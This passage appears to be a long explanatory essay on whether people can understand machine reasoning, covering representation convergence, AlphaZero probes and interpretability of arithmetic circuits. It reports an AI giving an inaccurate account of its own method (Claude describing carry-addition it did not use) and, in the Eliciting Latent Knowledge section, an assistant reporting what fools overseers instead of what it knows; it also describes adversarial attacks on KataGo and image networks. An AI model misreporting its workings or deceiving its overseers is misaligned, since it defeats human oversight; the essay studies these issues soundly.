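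*Draft/WIP*, an unfinished online essay, suggests that working memory limits which concepts people can invent, because they must hold all the parts of a new concept in mind at once. Some concepts would then be too complex for even the cleverest person in a field. But the parts can be concepts formed earlier, so the limit applies to each step, and people can take as many steps as they like. For example, a student who has learned what velocity is can go on to acceleration without thinking about distance and time separately.

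This answer assumes that useful intermediate concepts exist. If a machine's decision depended on fifty variables and no smaller group of them meant anything by itself, people could still calculate the result step by step, but the steps would not give them concepts they could use to understand the decision.

### Can we add what the brain lacks?

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis argue that a limit on the unaided brain isn't necessarily a limit on what people can understand, because people can extend their minds with tools. We can't see ultraviolet light, but we can build a detector that turns it into an image we can see. Boudry thinks paper and mathematics extend thought in much the same way, and other people's minds extend it further. In *The end of science?* the three add metaphor and analogy, which explain strange things in terms of familiar ones. They point out that people can combine these aids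 and keep inventing more. So anyone who claims that a problem is permanently closed to us has to show that no combination of aids would help. Boudry complains that McGinn hardly considers such aids.

That is a fair demand to make of McGinn, but it doesn't show that some combination will always work. A detector helps because it translates ultraviolet light into something visible without losing what matters. We can be much less sure that every concept has a translation that fits into a few chunks. The gradual slowdown that Boudry and his colleagues allow for could, in practice, leave people ignorant of something for as long as a permanent limit would.

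Deutsch holds that computers can make up for any lack of speed or memory. He went further in *David Deutsch*, where he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people could also make up for missing special hardware, such as a part of the brain needed for love or mathematical insight. He argued that such a part could only send electrical signals and alter chemical levels, so an artificial device that computed the right signals could replace it.

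Such a device would do much more than a notebook, since it could let a person relate ten variables at once instead of four. Nobody has built one, but the claim is only about what is possible in principle. It is unclear whether a person changed in this way would still show what humans can understand. Deutsch also told Patel that an ape could probably be given a fully human intellect by rewiring its neurons. If rewiring counts as help, apes too can understand quantum mechanics in principle, and we learn little about humans in particular from the universality thesis. Deutsch could answer that the ape would need a new program, while people already have the right one and need only more speed and memory. But this assumes that our program is universal, which his critics doubt.

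Patel's main objection was that people differ enormously. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest literacy level, and said that people at this level can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether the idea that all people are universal explainers collapses if these people could never explain quantum computing.

Deutsch accepted that severe brain damage can put some things out of reach, but he said that a problem affecting a quarter of the population must come from what people have learned. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak. Someone brought up to think in terms of pride and fear rather than logic would have to learn much of another culture before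 starting on quantum computing.

The survey is weaker evidence than Patel suggested. It dates from 1992 and tested people in English. About a quarter of those in the lowest level were immigrants, some of whom were probably still learning the language. According to the survey's report, many people at that level could total a deposit slip.

Patel then turned to identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores he said have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. (The best-known study, which Thomas Bouchard and colleagues published in 1990, found about 0.7.) Deutsch suggested that something in the twins' appearance might lead adults to treat them alike at an important age. Patel doubted that researchers had missed a trait that parents respond to so reliably. Patel's argument is stronger, because Deutsch named no such trait and could explain away almost any result the same way.

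However, the twin studies measured how similar people are after ordinary upbringings, not what a person could learn with a patient teacher and unlimited time. Height is strongly heritable too, yet average height rose a great deal in many countries over the twentieth century. The weak version of the universality thesis would also hold if only some people could follow a given explanation, because it concerns what humanity as a whole can understand. Patel's objection is strongest against the idea that anyone who can talk and reason can learn anything anyone else can.

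### Can a group understand what no member does?

The proof of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, is probably too long for anyone to have checked every page. A group is a collection of moves, such as the rotations of a square. Two moves in a row always amount to another move in the collection, and each move can be undone. Simple groups can't be broken down into smaller ones, much as prime numbers can't be factored. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, mostly between the 1950s and 2004, in several hundred papers that fill more than 10,000 pages.

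They could share the work because the proof divides into cases. Someone working on one case needs to know what the others proved, but not how they proved it, just as a chess master can use a chunk without thinking about each piece. Several specialists know how the whole argument fits together, and for every part there is, or once was, someone who understood it in detail.

The philosopher John Hardwig examined people's reliance on the expertise of others in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). One example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had all the expertise behind the result or could have done the whole experiment alone. Hardwig concluded that we have to accept one of two uncomfortable views: either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, by trusting others who do, or only the group knows it.

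Hardwig wrote about knowledge, but understanding is harder to get from other people. A mathematician who trusts the specialists can know that there are exactly 26 exceptions and use that fact in a proof, but trust alone won't let her explain why there are not 27. The specialists could explain it together, since each can say what would go wrong in their own part of the proof if an assumption changed. That is a good reason to say that the group understands the result. A million clerks running a language model on paper could not answer such questions about the model, however well they were organised.

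A research community can also be wrong about what it understands. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one large case rested on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages. As experts retire, a community may also come to trust a proof that it no longer understands. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon started a shorter version of the proof partly to prevent this, though they expected it to take thousands of pages too.

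### Asking a machine to explain the machine

AI systems could become members of such a group. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has worked on what people would need from these systems to supervise a machine that contains more knowledge than they have. He uses "universality" in his own sense. A person with AI assistants is universal with respect to a computation if together they have all the knowledge it contains. More exactly, we would have no reason to prefer any beliefs we could reasonably attribute to the computation over the answers of the person and the assistants.

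Suppose a network approves a bridge design even though a pattern of activity inside it indicates that one joint will crack. The assisted person should then be able to find out about the joint. No one could trace billions of weights alone, so Christiano imagines the person dividing the question among assistants, who divide their parts among more assistants until each part is small enough to answer. As with the classification of simple groups, this works only if the answers they pass on can be short. If the information about the joint is spread over millions of weights and no part of it means anything on its own, the assistants will have little to report.

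One objection is that the assistants may be as opaque as the network, which would leave people with two networks they don't understand. Christiano proposes starting with an assistant weak enough for a person to check, then using many copies of it to help check a slightly stronger one, and so on. No one has to supervise a system far beyond what they and their assistants can handle, though a mistake at one stage could carry over into the next.

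Training an assistant to be honest poses a further problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. Thieves might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI may register the theft, so people train an assistant to report what the AI knows. But they can only reward answers that look right to them. In every case they can check, an assistant that reports what a person watching the camera would believe earns as much reward as an honest one, and it gives the wrong answer when the picture fools them. The three had found no training method they could show would always produce the honest assistant.

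People can still get help from an assistant they don't understand if they have some way to test what it tells them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they had not read. Two language models with access to the story argued for opposite answers, and the people could see which quotations were genuine, so they had evidence that didn't depend on trusting either model. The people answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without help.

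Christiano's standard also concerns only knowing the right answers, which is less than the universality thesis requires. The person supervising the bridge network could learn from the assistants that the joint will crack without learning how the network reached that prediction. To explain how, the assistants would have to find a description that the person can take in a few chunks at a time.

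## Do machines arrive at the same concepts as people?

An assistant can explain a network's reasoning much more easily if the network uses concepts that people already have. If the bridge network represents cracking, the assistant can report that in a word. But if the network sorts joints by a property that no engineer has ever used, the assistant has to teach that concept before it can explain anything else.

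Researchers disagree about whether machines will arrive at the same concepts as people. Some expect different concepts because many kinds of mind are possible, while others expect similar ones because there are few good ways to describe the world.

### The space of possible minds

In a 1984 essay, the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about what he called the space of possible minds. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) that this space includes the minds of animals and extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build.

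Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used this picture in his essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* to argue that we should avoid saying that all minds do something or that none do. He draws humanity as a tiny dot on a large map, because people share one brain architecture. AIs need not share anything, and he thinks two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He then considers every mind whose design fits into a trillion bits. There are about 2^1,000,000,000,000 such designs, so a claim about all minds has that many chances to be wrong. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and argues there are infinitely many.

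This is a good reason not to predict an AI's behaviour by imagining ourselves in its place. But we can't infer much from it about the AIs that people will build, for much the same reason that we couldn't infer much from LeCun's count of possible functions about what people can understand. Training keeps the designs that succeed at a task rather than picking them at random, and successful designs may have a lot in common even if there are infinitely many of them. Some claims also hold for every program. For example, Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he claims only that for almost any *logically consistent* property we can imagine, some possible mind has it.

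### Why simple ideas might be universal

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected much more agreement. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he predicted that people could talk to aliens willing to cooperate, because both would have arrived at the same basic ideas.

Minsky's evidence included an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow, in which they looked at what the few thousand simplest Turing machines did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, in the sense that they repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky inferred that any other way of counting must be far more complicated, so any search through simple procedures, including evolution, will find ordinary counting first.

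Minsky also observed that you can't change arithmetic slightly. If 139 and 145 are the same number, then their difference, 6, has to equal zero, and 4 + 5 has to equal 3. Such a system has uses in mathematics, but you can't count sheep with it. Minsky's explanation is that very few short sets of rules exist, and each has an enormous number of consequences. If you alter one consequence, usually no other short set of rules produces the altered version.

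Minsky called his own arguments very weak. One weakness is that the order of his list depends on the notation used for the programs. Translating programs from one universal language to another adds at most a fixed length, which hardly matters for long programs but can matter a lot for tiny ones like his. He also expected the principle to fail for complicated ideas, which can come in many variations. Aliens might therefore share our numbers, and perhaps our notions of object, cause and goal, but have different ideas about what makes a bridge safe.

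The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gives a reason why minds might share more complicated concepts too. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, each with its own position and speed. Collisions scramble these details so quickly that anyone predicting how the air will affect its surroundings can ignore nearly all of them and use the temperature and pressure instead. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, from 2021, is that most of the world can be summarised like this, and that many kinds of mind will learn the same summaries, including the ones people use.

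The air is a favourable example for Wentworth's hypothesis because almost everything outside the container responds to the same few quantities. The useful summary of a chair depends more on who is using it, since a person needs it to bear their weight while a termite needs it to be made of wood. The hypothesis needs testing on concepts like "chair".

### Do networks agree with one another?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a measurable version of the idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They suggest that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network trained on either should recover a similar picture of it.

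Each network turns an input into a list of activations, and two inputs are neighbours if their lists are similar. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether the same inputs are neighbours in both. Comparing them unit by unit makes no sense, because unit 7 in one network has no particular connection with unit 7 in the other. To compare an image model with a language model, researchers give the image model a set of photographs and the language model their captions. Here is an invented example with six photographs.

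| Item | Nearest in the image model | Nearest in the language model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | dog | dog | yes |
| Dog | cat | cat | yes |
| Rabbit | dog | cat | no |
| Tomato | fire engine | rabbit | no |
| Fire engine | tomato | bus | no |
| Bus | fire engine | fire engine | yes |

Perhaps the image model puts the tomato beside the fire engine because both are red. The two models agree on the nearest neighbour for three of the six items, so they score 0.5. Picking neighbours at random would score 0.2 on average, because each item has five possible neighbours. Researchers usually compare several neighbours per item. If the two models share three of an item's ten nearest neighbours, that item scores 0.3.

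Huh and colleagues took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions and compared the ten images a vision model represented as most similar to each image with the ten captions a language model represented as most similar to its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its groupings matched those of the vision models. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on more of 19 visual tasks represented images more similarly. They suggest that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one, so capable networks are more likely to end up with similar ones. They also suggest that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

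They prove a version of their hypothesis for a simplified world. Suppose it rains 10% of the time and someone nearby has an umbrella up 5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 0.5% of the time. If they actually coincide 4% of the time, that is eight times as often. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information of rain and umbrellas:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

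The PMI here is 3, using logarithms to base 2. It would be zero for unrelated events and negative for events that coincide less often than chance would predict. A common way to train a network is to have it distinguish things that occur close together from things paired at random. Huh and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a network that does this perfectly will measure the similarity of two things as their PMI plus a constant. If each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, the pictures coincide as often as the events do, and so do the sentences. A network trained on the pictures and another trained on the sentences will then arrive at the same similarities.

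Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and Huh and colleagues admit that no photograph can show "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two networks can form matching representations only of information that both receive. By the same reasoning, a machine with senses people lack could develop concepts that people would not form from their own experience, though people might still learn those concepts by using instruments.

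Colours come closer to the ideal case. The team arranged colours by how often they appeared near one another in small photographs, and colour words by how similar they were in a language model. Both arrangements resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also supports this, reporting that what vision and language models have in common reflects fine distinctions that people make.

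But the highest score for agreement between images and text in the original study was only 0.16 out of 1. Neighbours picked at random would have scored about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or real disagreement.

### What the retests found

Some ways of measuring similarity give high scores to networks that have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). If two networks each have thousands of units and researchers compare them on only a thousand items, some units will rise and fall together by chance, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks do too, because researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two 40-layer networks have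 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the pairs, so that the picture of the cat might go with the caption for the bus. They recalculated the score for many shuffles and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. Most of the evidence that networks were converging on the same overall arrangement then disappeared. Image and language models still agreed to a significant degree about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were.

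Even agreement about neighbours depends on how many items the models can choose from. In the invented example, both models put the cat next to the dog, perhaps only because there was no other cat. With a million photographs, the image model might choose a cat in the same pose and the language model a cat of the same breed. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) added more items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, agreement between an image model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

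That is still far above chance, and a larger collection makes the test harder for any pair of models. But pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. One pair was two sizes of the same language model, which would be expected to agree, but another was two vision models trained in quite different ways. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between images and text stayed about the same however many items they added. So the vision and language models formed similar broad groups, such as cats, but arranged the items within each group differently.

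Longer captions narrowed the gap between the language models and the vision models but didn't close it, and the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Language models stronger than those in the original study agreed with vision models less than their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests would have predicted, though the trend of agreement rising with ability partly held for tests of everyday language. These comparisons require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't run them on the strongest commercial systems.

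*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between ability and agreement appears only when researchers compare nearest neighbours. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models resemble one another but rejects the Platonic part of the claim. It argues that representations can't converge on the probabilities of events in the world because those probabilities are not a representation.

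Two networks can also arrange things alike without representing the same things. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever a network receives a picture of a dog, and sometimes when it receives a fox at dusk. The pattern could stand for "dog", with occasional mistakes, or for "dog or fox at dusk", with none. Philosophers call this ambiguity the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that correlations between networks can't solve it. If a second network has a pattern that occurs for the same dogs and foxes, the two patterns match perfectly, but we still don't know what either stands for. The paper suggests looking at how networks use their representations in particular tasks.

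*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, may be the retest most relevant to the alien-reasoning hypothesis. The models' representations were most alike in the layers that process the question, and the similarity did not extend to the processing that led to the answer. The representations were also most alike on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Part of the similarity came from the models' shared design, since even untrained models with random weights had somewhat similar representations. Two systems can therefore represent a question in much the same way and then reason about it differently.

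### Comparing networks with people

Even if machines agree with each other, they may not agree with people. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues directly compared how machines and people group 1,854 everyday objects. They repeatedly asked two language models, one text-only and one that could also process pictures, which of three objects was the odd one out. Given a hammer, a saw and a strawberry, most people would pick the strawberry. From 4.7 million of the models' answers, the team worked out 66 numbers for each object that predicted which objects a model would treat as similar. Most of the numbers had an obvious meaning, such as how much the object had to do with animals or food. They were similar to the numbers that other researchers had derived from people's choices, and they also corresponded to activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

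However, these models had learned from text that people wrote. Hammers and saws often appear in the same sentences, so a model could copy our categories from our writing without having any use for them. Pictures have a similar problem, because people choose what to photograph. People also choose a network's training tasks and design, often with human performance as the goal, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A language model that groups objects as we do is therefore weak evidence that other minds would arrive at our concepts on their own. It is more informative when a network differs from us despite having learned from human material.

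Chen Shani, Yann LeCun and two colleagues found in 2025 that language models and people categorize things somewhat differently. Categories save effort by letting one word stand for many things, but they also lose information. Calling both a robin and a penguin a "bird" saves memory but hides the fact that one of them can't fly. The team compared language models with psychologists' records of how people had sorted about a thousand items into 34 categories. The models' groups matched the human ones well above chance, but captured only a little of people's sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. By the team's measure, the models' categories also balanced saving memory and preserving information more efficiently than human categories, which carried extra detail. People may need that detail for things the measure ignores, such as deciding what to do with a bird. The comparison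 relied mainly on how the models represent single words in isolation, so it may have missed finer distinctions that appear when a model processes a whole text.

Image networks can differ from us more strikingly. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave random new labels to small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as dogs, cats and lorries. They changed each photograph's pixels very slightly until an existing network gave the new label. A photograph labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog to a person. They then trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures. It correctly labelled 63% of ordinary photographs, when guessing would have given 10%. So the tiny changes must have contained patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, though people don't notice them.

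Networks with different designs also tend to rely on many of the same patterns, which is why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another. So networks can converge on features that people don't use. People do have some sensitivity to these patterns, though. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Somewhat more often than chance, people chose the version that had been altered to make a network label it a cat, even when neither version looked anything like one.

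Researchers have described some of these differences in ordinary words. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the answer given was one of the two, people went by shape about 96% of the time, and a widely used image network did so about 22% of the time. The network relied on texture, which is an unusual way to recognise a cat but one that people can understand.

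In the same year as Veerabadran's results, Jenelle Feather and colleagues studied which differences between inputs networks ignore. A mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light, and scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather's team made metamers for networks by starting with noise and adjusting it until it produced nearly the same activations in one layer as, for example, a photograph of a dog. The network then usually classified both as a dog. But when the team matched one of the later layers, people mostly couldn't recognise the metamers. The same happened with networks trained to recognise speech. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, so each network had learned to ignore different things. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable networks all end up with the same representation. However, training networks to resist small misleading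 changes to their inputs did make their metamers easier for people to recognise.

### Machines that learned without human examples

A better test of whether other minds would find our concepts is to look for them in a system that never learned from people. DeepMind's program AlphaZero was given the rules of chess but no human games, and it became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts inside its network.

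The team took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, an older chess program that judges positions with a formula people wrote by hand. The formula includes terms for king safety and how freely the pieces can move, among other things. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player has a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. For each concept they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of one layer's activations that predicts the concept's value in a given position. A layer has 16,384 activations, so a probe that could use them all freely might pick up accidental patterns. To reduce this risk, the team penalised probes that used many activations and tested the probes on positions they had not used for fitting. As controls, they fitted some probes to the bare description of the board instead of the activations, and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept's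 values.

Many of the concepts were present in AlphaZero's network. From about 64,000 training steps onwards, probes halfway through the network accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Other probes detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate in later layers. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation of a position depended mostly on which pieces each side had, and king safety became important only later. A second training run from scratch gave very similar results.

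Some of the mismatches also made sense. In all 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search plays out such captures before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the possible capture.

This is much better evidence for convergence than anything from a language model, and it fits Minsky's argument. Threats follow from the rules of chess, and it is hard to see how anyone could play well without tracking them. Some human influence remains, since the test positions came from human games and people designed the network. A probe also shows only that information is present. A probe for king safety might instead be detecting that the queens have left the board, which usually makes kings safer. The team didn't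 change the activations to test whether AlphaZero used the concepts. Probes for a few concepts, many involving pawns, worked badly or not at all, perhaps because the penalty made them hard to detect.

A machine can also arrive at human concepts in a different order. Human chess players at first overwhelmingly opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, and later tried a wider range of openings. AlphaZero started with all the openings and narrowed them down. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that taught itself Go, discovered many standard human sequences of moves but was slow to understand ladders, long chases across the board that human beginners learn in their first lessons. The network passed information between neighbouring points one layer at a time, so a pattern that crossed the whole board was probably hard for it, whereas a person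 can follow the zigzag with a finger. If an idea that is simple for one learner is difficult for another, Minsky can't assume that every search will find the same ideas early.

A program can reach superhuman strength and still lack a reliable version of one of its game's most basic concepts. KataGo, another Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, plays better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to look for its weaknesses. In its most successful attack, the opponent lets KataGo surround a small group of stones and then surrounds KataGo's ring. Any decent player can see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save it. The attack beat a superhuman version of the program in more than 97% of games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

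Unlike chess and Go, DNA is not a human invention. In 2025 Garyk Brixi and colleagues described Evo 2, a model that learned to predict the next letter in about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. It received no textbooks or labels for the parts of a gene, but the team found activity in the network that marked the borders between exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep when they make a protein, and introns, the parts they cut out. Biologists discovered this division through laboratory work in the 1970s, so people and the network reached the same concept from very different evidence.

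Brixi's team could recognise the borders because biologists already had a word for them. When a pattern of activity matches nothing in a textbook, it may be noise or an undiscovered fact about genes, and researchers can't tell which by comparing it with known concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games have features that human games lack, which raises the same problem. To find out what such a pattern does, researchers have to follow it through the network's calculations.

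## When researchers open a network, can they understand the procedure they find?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's weights and activations to work out the procedure it follows. Its most complete success so far is with small networks that do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 10 + 4 = 2 because four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

### Adding by turning

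In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They showed it the answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorised these and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen, so it must have found a general method. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

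The team found that the network turns numbers into angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Adding them gives 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock.

A network has no hands to turn. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which on a clock are how far the tip of the hand is above the centre and how far it is to the right. It can then add two angles without ever handling the angles themselves:

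cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 7 the cosine is −0.87 and the sine is −0.5, and for 8 they are −0.5 and −0.87. The formulas give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, so the tip is level with the centre and as far right as it can go, at 3 o'clock.

The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. On an ordinary clock, the right answer scores 1 and the hours on either side score 0.87. On a dial with 113 hours, they would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the answers reliably. The network avoids this problem by using five dials at once, each with the numbers in a different order. Going from one number to the next turns the hand by about 45° on one dial and 166° on another. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five. If the dials count equally, it scores 5 in total, and the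 numbers just before and after it each score about −2.

The network might have produced these patterns without using them, so the team altered them to find out. They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units in the main layer with values calculated from sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Deleting any one of the five dials from the output greatly increased the network's error, while deleting everything except the dials cut the error by 70%. When they removed only the ten combinations of activations that carry the dials, the network did worse than guessing. The team also found that the network had begun to build the method after about 1,400 training passes, long before its test results improved.

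Nobody designed this method for the network or would teach it to a child, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry can follow it. Although the procedure was unfamiliar, its concepts were old. Ptolemy used an equivalent of the formulas in the second century to calculate astronomical tables.

### A second method for the same sums

The formulas require the network to multiply one input by another. Networks can do this through attention, the mechanism that moves information between words in a language model. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network whose attention could not vary with the input, and it learned a different method. They named the first method Clock and the second Pizza.

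The Pizza method also places numbers around a circle, but then finds the point halfway between them. For 7 and 8 this point lies at 225°, just inside the rim. On an ordinary clock it works like this:

| Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre (rim = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 = 3 | 225° | 0.97 |
| 1 + 2 = 3 | 45° | 0.97 |
| 5 + 10 = 3 | 225° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | none | 0 |

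The directions 45° and 225° are opposite ends of one line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on that line, and each other sum has its own line, so the network only has to find which pair of thin, opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre, which is on every line.

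Zhong and colleagues used a dial with 59 numbers, none exactly opposite another but some nearly so. When they restricted the network to one of its circles, it got 33% of sums right and made the errors expected from the Pizza method. With three circles, it got 91% right. The Pizza formula also accounted for 99% of the variation in the one-circle outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Small changes in a network's design could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks learned neither.

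Because 45° and 225° stand for the same sum, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. Nobody had explained how its units did this until 2024, when Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found that the units together estimate the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin strips, a method students learn as numerical integration.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 7 is the only number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In both kinds of network, each group of units narrows the answer to a roughly evenly spaced set of numbers, and the sets overlap at the right one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in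 Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method again in a network that receives the numbers as pictures and draws the answer. So networks that look quite different in detail can do much the same thing, as column multiplication and repeated doubling do.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models are harder to study because a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024 by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using 30 million artificial units, called features. Only a few hundred features are active at a time, and many respond to something people can name. The team traced how features influenced one another on a particular prompt,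 then tested the result by changing those features in the original model.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the team replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

To add 36 and 59, the model works along two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other looks up only the last digit, which is 5 whenever a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The model then combines the two to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers suppressed the signal that the first number ends in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the signal for the 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 to 6, but it answered 91, so this account is incomplete.

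The model uses the same lookup outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 + 9 was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think it learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add by a separate process that left it no record of its own method.

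Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers rather than with the steps they take. In three open models with six to eight billion weights, they found the numbers from 0 to 99 arranged along a kind of spiral. It rises steadily as the numbers get larger and also goes round four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Numbers with the same last digit are therefore at the same place on the circle that repeats every 10.

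To check that the models use this shape, the researchers gave a model a sum, then replaced its activations for the first number with either the real activations for a different number or values calculated from the staircase. The calculated values moved the model towards the new answer 86% as strongly as the real activations did. For multiplying a number by 1.5, the figure was only 66%, so models probably also use something else for that task. In GPT-J, one of the models, the researchers could identify which layers turned the two numbers into their sum. They suspected that these layers used the formulas above but couldn't isolate the calculation.

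These findings may describe the same procedure in two ways, since the circle of ten gives the last digit and the slower parts of the staircase give the rough size. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each favour certain answers, rather than a single method. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had features for sums that begin with particular digits, which don't fit neatly onto any circle. A person can understand every rule in such a bag but may find no description of the whole that is shorter than a list of the rules.

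### What the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they write, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Neuronpedia reports that researchers at five organisations later reproduced and extended the method, but that doesn't change how much it leaves out.

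Some of the missing part is activity that the features fail to reproduce. The Anthropic team measured an error of about 22% for their 30 million features. Even a small error can make a model much worse at predicting text. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from 16 million features. It predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

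*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined feature-finding networks of different sizes and split their error into two parts. One part, a weighted sum of the original activations, shrank as the number of features grew. The other part stayed about the same in the middle layers unless the researchers let more features be active at once. The paper's reasoning suggests that undiscovered features are mostly in the part that shrinks. If so, much of the other part may come from the method and reveal little about what the model represents.

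The Anthropic method also doesn't explain how the model's attention is computed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku picked 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the tracing showed that the model had marked that option as correct, but not the computation that led it to do so.

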